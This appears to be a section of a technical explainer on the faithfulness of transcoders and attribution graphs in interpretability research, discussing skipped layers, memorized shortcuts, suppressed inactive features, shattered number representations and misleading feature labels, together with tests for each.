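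Skipped steps tend to raise the replacement score, so a high score can accompany many active features in early layers and very few in late ones, a pattern that Lange and colleagues treat as a warning sign. The highest-scoring CLT in the comparison by Zhuo and colleagues averages 13.8 active features in layer 3 and 0.9 in the last layer, where features from earlier layers do part of the reconstruction. This would be a reason to test for skipped steps, though it doesn't prove that the CLT skips any.

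The most direct test is to block the signal between two layers. The behaviour should persist if the later layer only strengthens a signal the earlier one already produced, and break if the later layer turns an intermediate result into something new.

#### Responses and possible remedies

In the online discussion of the toy network, one reader asked for inputs other than +1 and −1 on which the CLT might give a different answer from the original network. Lange agreed that this would be interesting but argued that faithfulness requires more than matching answers on unfamiliar inputs. Two programs could multiply any numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. The reader replied that he cared about an unfaithful circuit only if it led to wrong predictions.

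If a transcoder uses a different method from the model but always gives the same answers, the graph can still be used to predict the model's answers. But it can't reliably show whether the model reasoned through a problem or recalled the answer, because a shortcut in the transcoder would look like recall.

Lange and colleagues thought the most promising remedy was to penalize what a feature writes to each layer separately. The feature in the example above would then incur a penalty of 4 instead of 2. Another commenter had tried a version of this on CLTs for Qwen-3 and saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers. Lange and colleagues also suggest letting features write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. They had not tested this restriction, and it would probably lower the replacement score by making paths longer. Anyone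 who chose between transcoders by score alone might therefore reject the more faithful one.

### Shortcuts within a single layer

PLTs can't skip layers, but they can still compute a layer's output in the wrong way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. The layer needs two neurons per input:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

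A transcoder trained on random inputs learns almost exactly these units. Olah then replaced 5% of the training data with copies of one example, p, in which the first three inputs are 1 and the rest are 0. With this data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that recognizes p and outputs all of p at once. The transcoder has memorized p, but the original layer has no such unit and processes p like any other input.

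The sparsity penalty again favors the memorized solution, which uses only one active feature for p, while the correct one uses three. Olah found that the effect depended on the amount of repetition and the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the memorized feature is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes its activation to the first three outputs. On p, the activation is 1 and the output is correct. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.5, the true output is (0.5, 1, 1), but the feature's activation also falls to 0.5, so the transcoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Each output in the transcoder depends on all three inputs, while each output in the original layer depends only on its own input.

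The reconstruction can be accurate on the repeated example, so the scores would stay the same or rise. Comparing Jacobians, as in the Gemma 3 test from the previous section, would reveal the difference. Olah trained the transcoder with a penalty for any mismatch between its Jacobian and the real layer's. The penalty compares the Jacobians' effects on random vectors to avoid computing the full matrices. It removed the memorized feature, but the features for the first three inputs remained slightly distorted.

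Olah presents the note as very preliminary, and the remedy has problems. A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with barely active features that have large weights and contribute almost nothing to the output. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because real neurons take part in many unrelated features, and some of their responses would be noise with respect to any one feature.

### Inactive features that affect the answer

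Attribution graphs include only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe features for familiar people in Claude 3.5 Haiku that suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because recognizing his name suppresses the "can't answer" features. The graph omits those features because they are inactive, so it leaves out this part of the explanation.

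Suppose a "can't answer" feature gets +4 from features for questions and −6 from features for a familiar name. Its total input is −2, so it stays inactive. Without the familiar name, its input would be +4 and the model might decline to answer. The −6 edge is crucial to the answer, but the graph omits both the edge and the feature it leads to.

A feature with zero activation doesn't affect the scores. All of its outgoing edges are zero, so it has no influence on the logit. Even if someone added it to the graph by hand, its weight in the completeness average would be zero.

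Comparing similar prompts can expose the omission. Ameisen and colleagues paired questions about known people with questions about invented ones, such as Michael Batkin, and looked at features that were active in at least one of the two. This works well if the researcher already suspects what the model suppressed. They also suggest ablating active features and recording which inactive ones become active, which would require many experiments but could find suppressed features that nobody had thought to look for.

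Averaging connections over many prompts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Researchers often ignore connections between features that are never active together, because most of these connections have no effect. But if one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so this filter discards their connection.

### Numbers broken into lookup tables

A model may represent related things as positions on a smooth shape, and a transcoder can break that shape into separate features. Lindsey and colleagues call this "shattering" and give numbers as an example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. A helix can represent both a number's size and repeating properties such as its last digit. Attribution graphs for addition instead contain lookup-table features for particular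 combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

Transcoder training rewards accurate outputs but doesn't reward representing nearby numbers in similar ways. A set of separate features can therefore match the model on each prompt without showing the pattern that connects them. Using more features, each more specific, would usually reduce the errors, so the scores could rise as the pattern became harder to see.

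The tables are not necessarily just a product of the transcoder, though. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a feature that reads two numbers directly can't detect their sum in one step. Its input before the threshold is one amount for the first number plus another for the second, apart from a constant, so

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4)

If the feature is active for both sums on the left, at least one sum on the right must also give it a positive input, even though neither equals 5. Some intermediate step is necessary, and the same restriction applies to the model's own neurons. So the lookup-table features may represent real steps in the computation while still hiding the helix.

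A similar question arises when GPT-2 completes the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be above 11. Lindsey and colleagues report that researchers at the company Goodfire found CLT features with very narrow roles, including one that activates only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11. An earlier study had described a more general mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues think the features are probably narrow because of training for sparsity.

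A graph for one prompt can't show which account is better, because it only describes how the model adds 57 and 39. Ameisen and colleagues studied addition more broadly by plotting feature activations over all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. One could also move a number's representation gradually along the proposed helix. If the model uses the helix, its answers should shift as the trigonometric account predicts. An account based on separate table entries gives no reason to expect that shift.

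### Labels that don't fit the features

Even a graph with the right features can mislead readers if people label them badly. Ameisen and colleagues first thought that one feature represented sums ending in 5, because such sums came next in the texts that activated it. Plots over all 10,000 sums showed that it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Addition is unusually easy to check this way. There is no complete set of examples for a feature labelled "harmful request", so similar mistakes may be more common there and harder to notice.

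Labels can also make a feature sound more general than it is. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a true "say during" feature should be, but each feature was active on only some of the prompts. Features in larger CLTs tended to be more specialized. Other features have several meanings. The group labelled "Michael Jordan" in one of their graphs includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

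Relabelling a feature never changes the scores. Larger CLTs tend to score higher, so the scores can rise even as broad labels such as "say during" become less accurate.

An intervention on the original prompt may not reveal a wrong label either. On 36 + 59, suppressing a feature should disturb the final 5 of the answer whether the feature represents 6 plus 9 or any sum that ends in 5. Testing the feature on 17 + 28 can distinguish the two labels, because only a feature for any sum that ends in 5 should be active there. Lange and colleagues ran this kind of check on their verb features with 20 new lists of present-tense verbs and 20 other texts. The features were active on only 11 of the lists and none of the other texts, so the label describes the kind of text that activates them but is too broad to predict which lists will.
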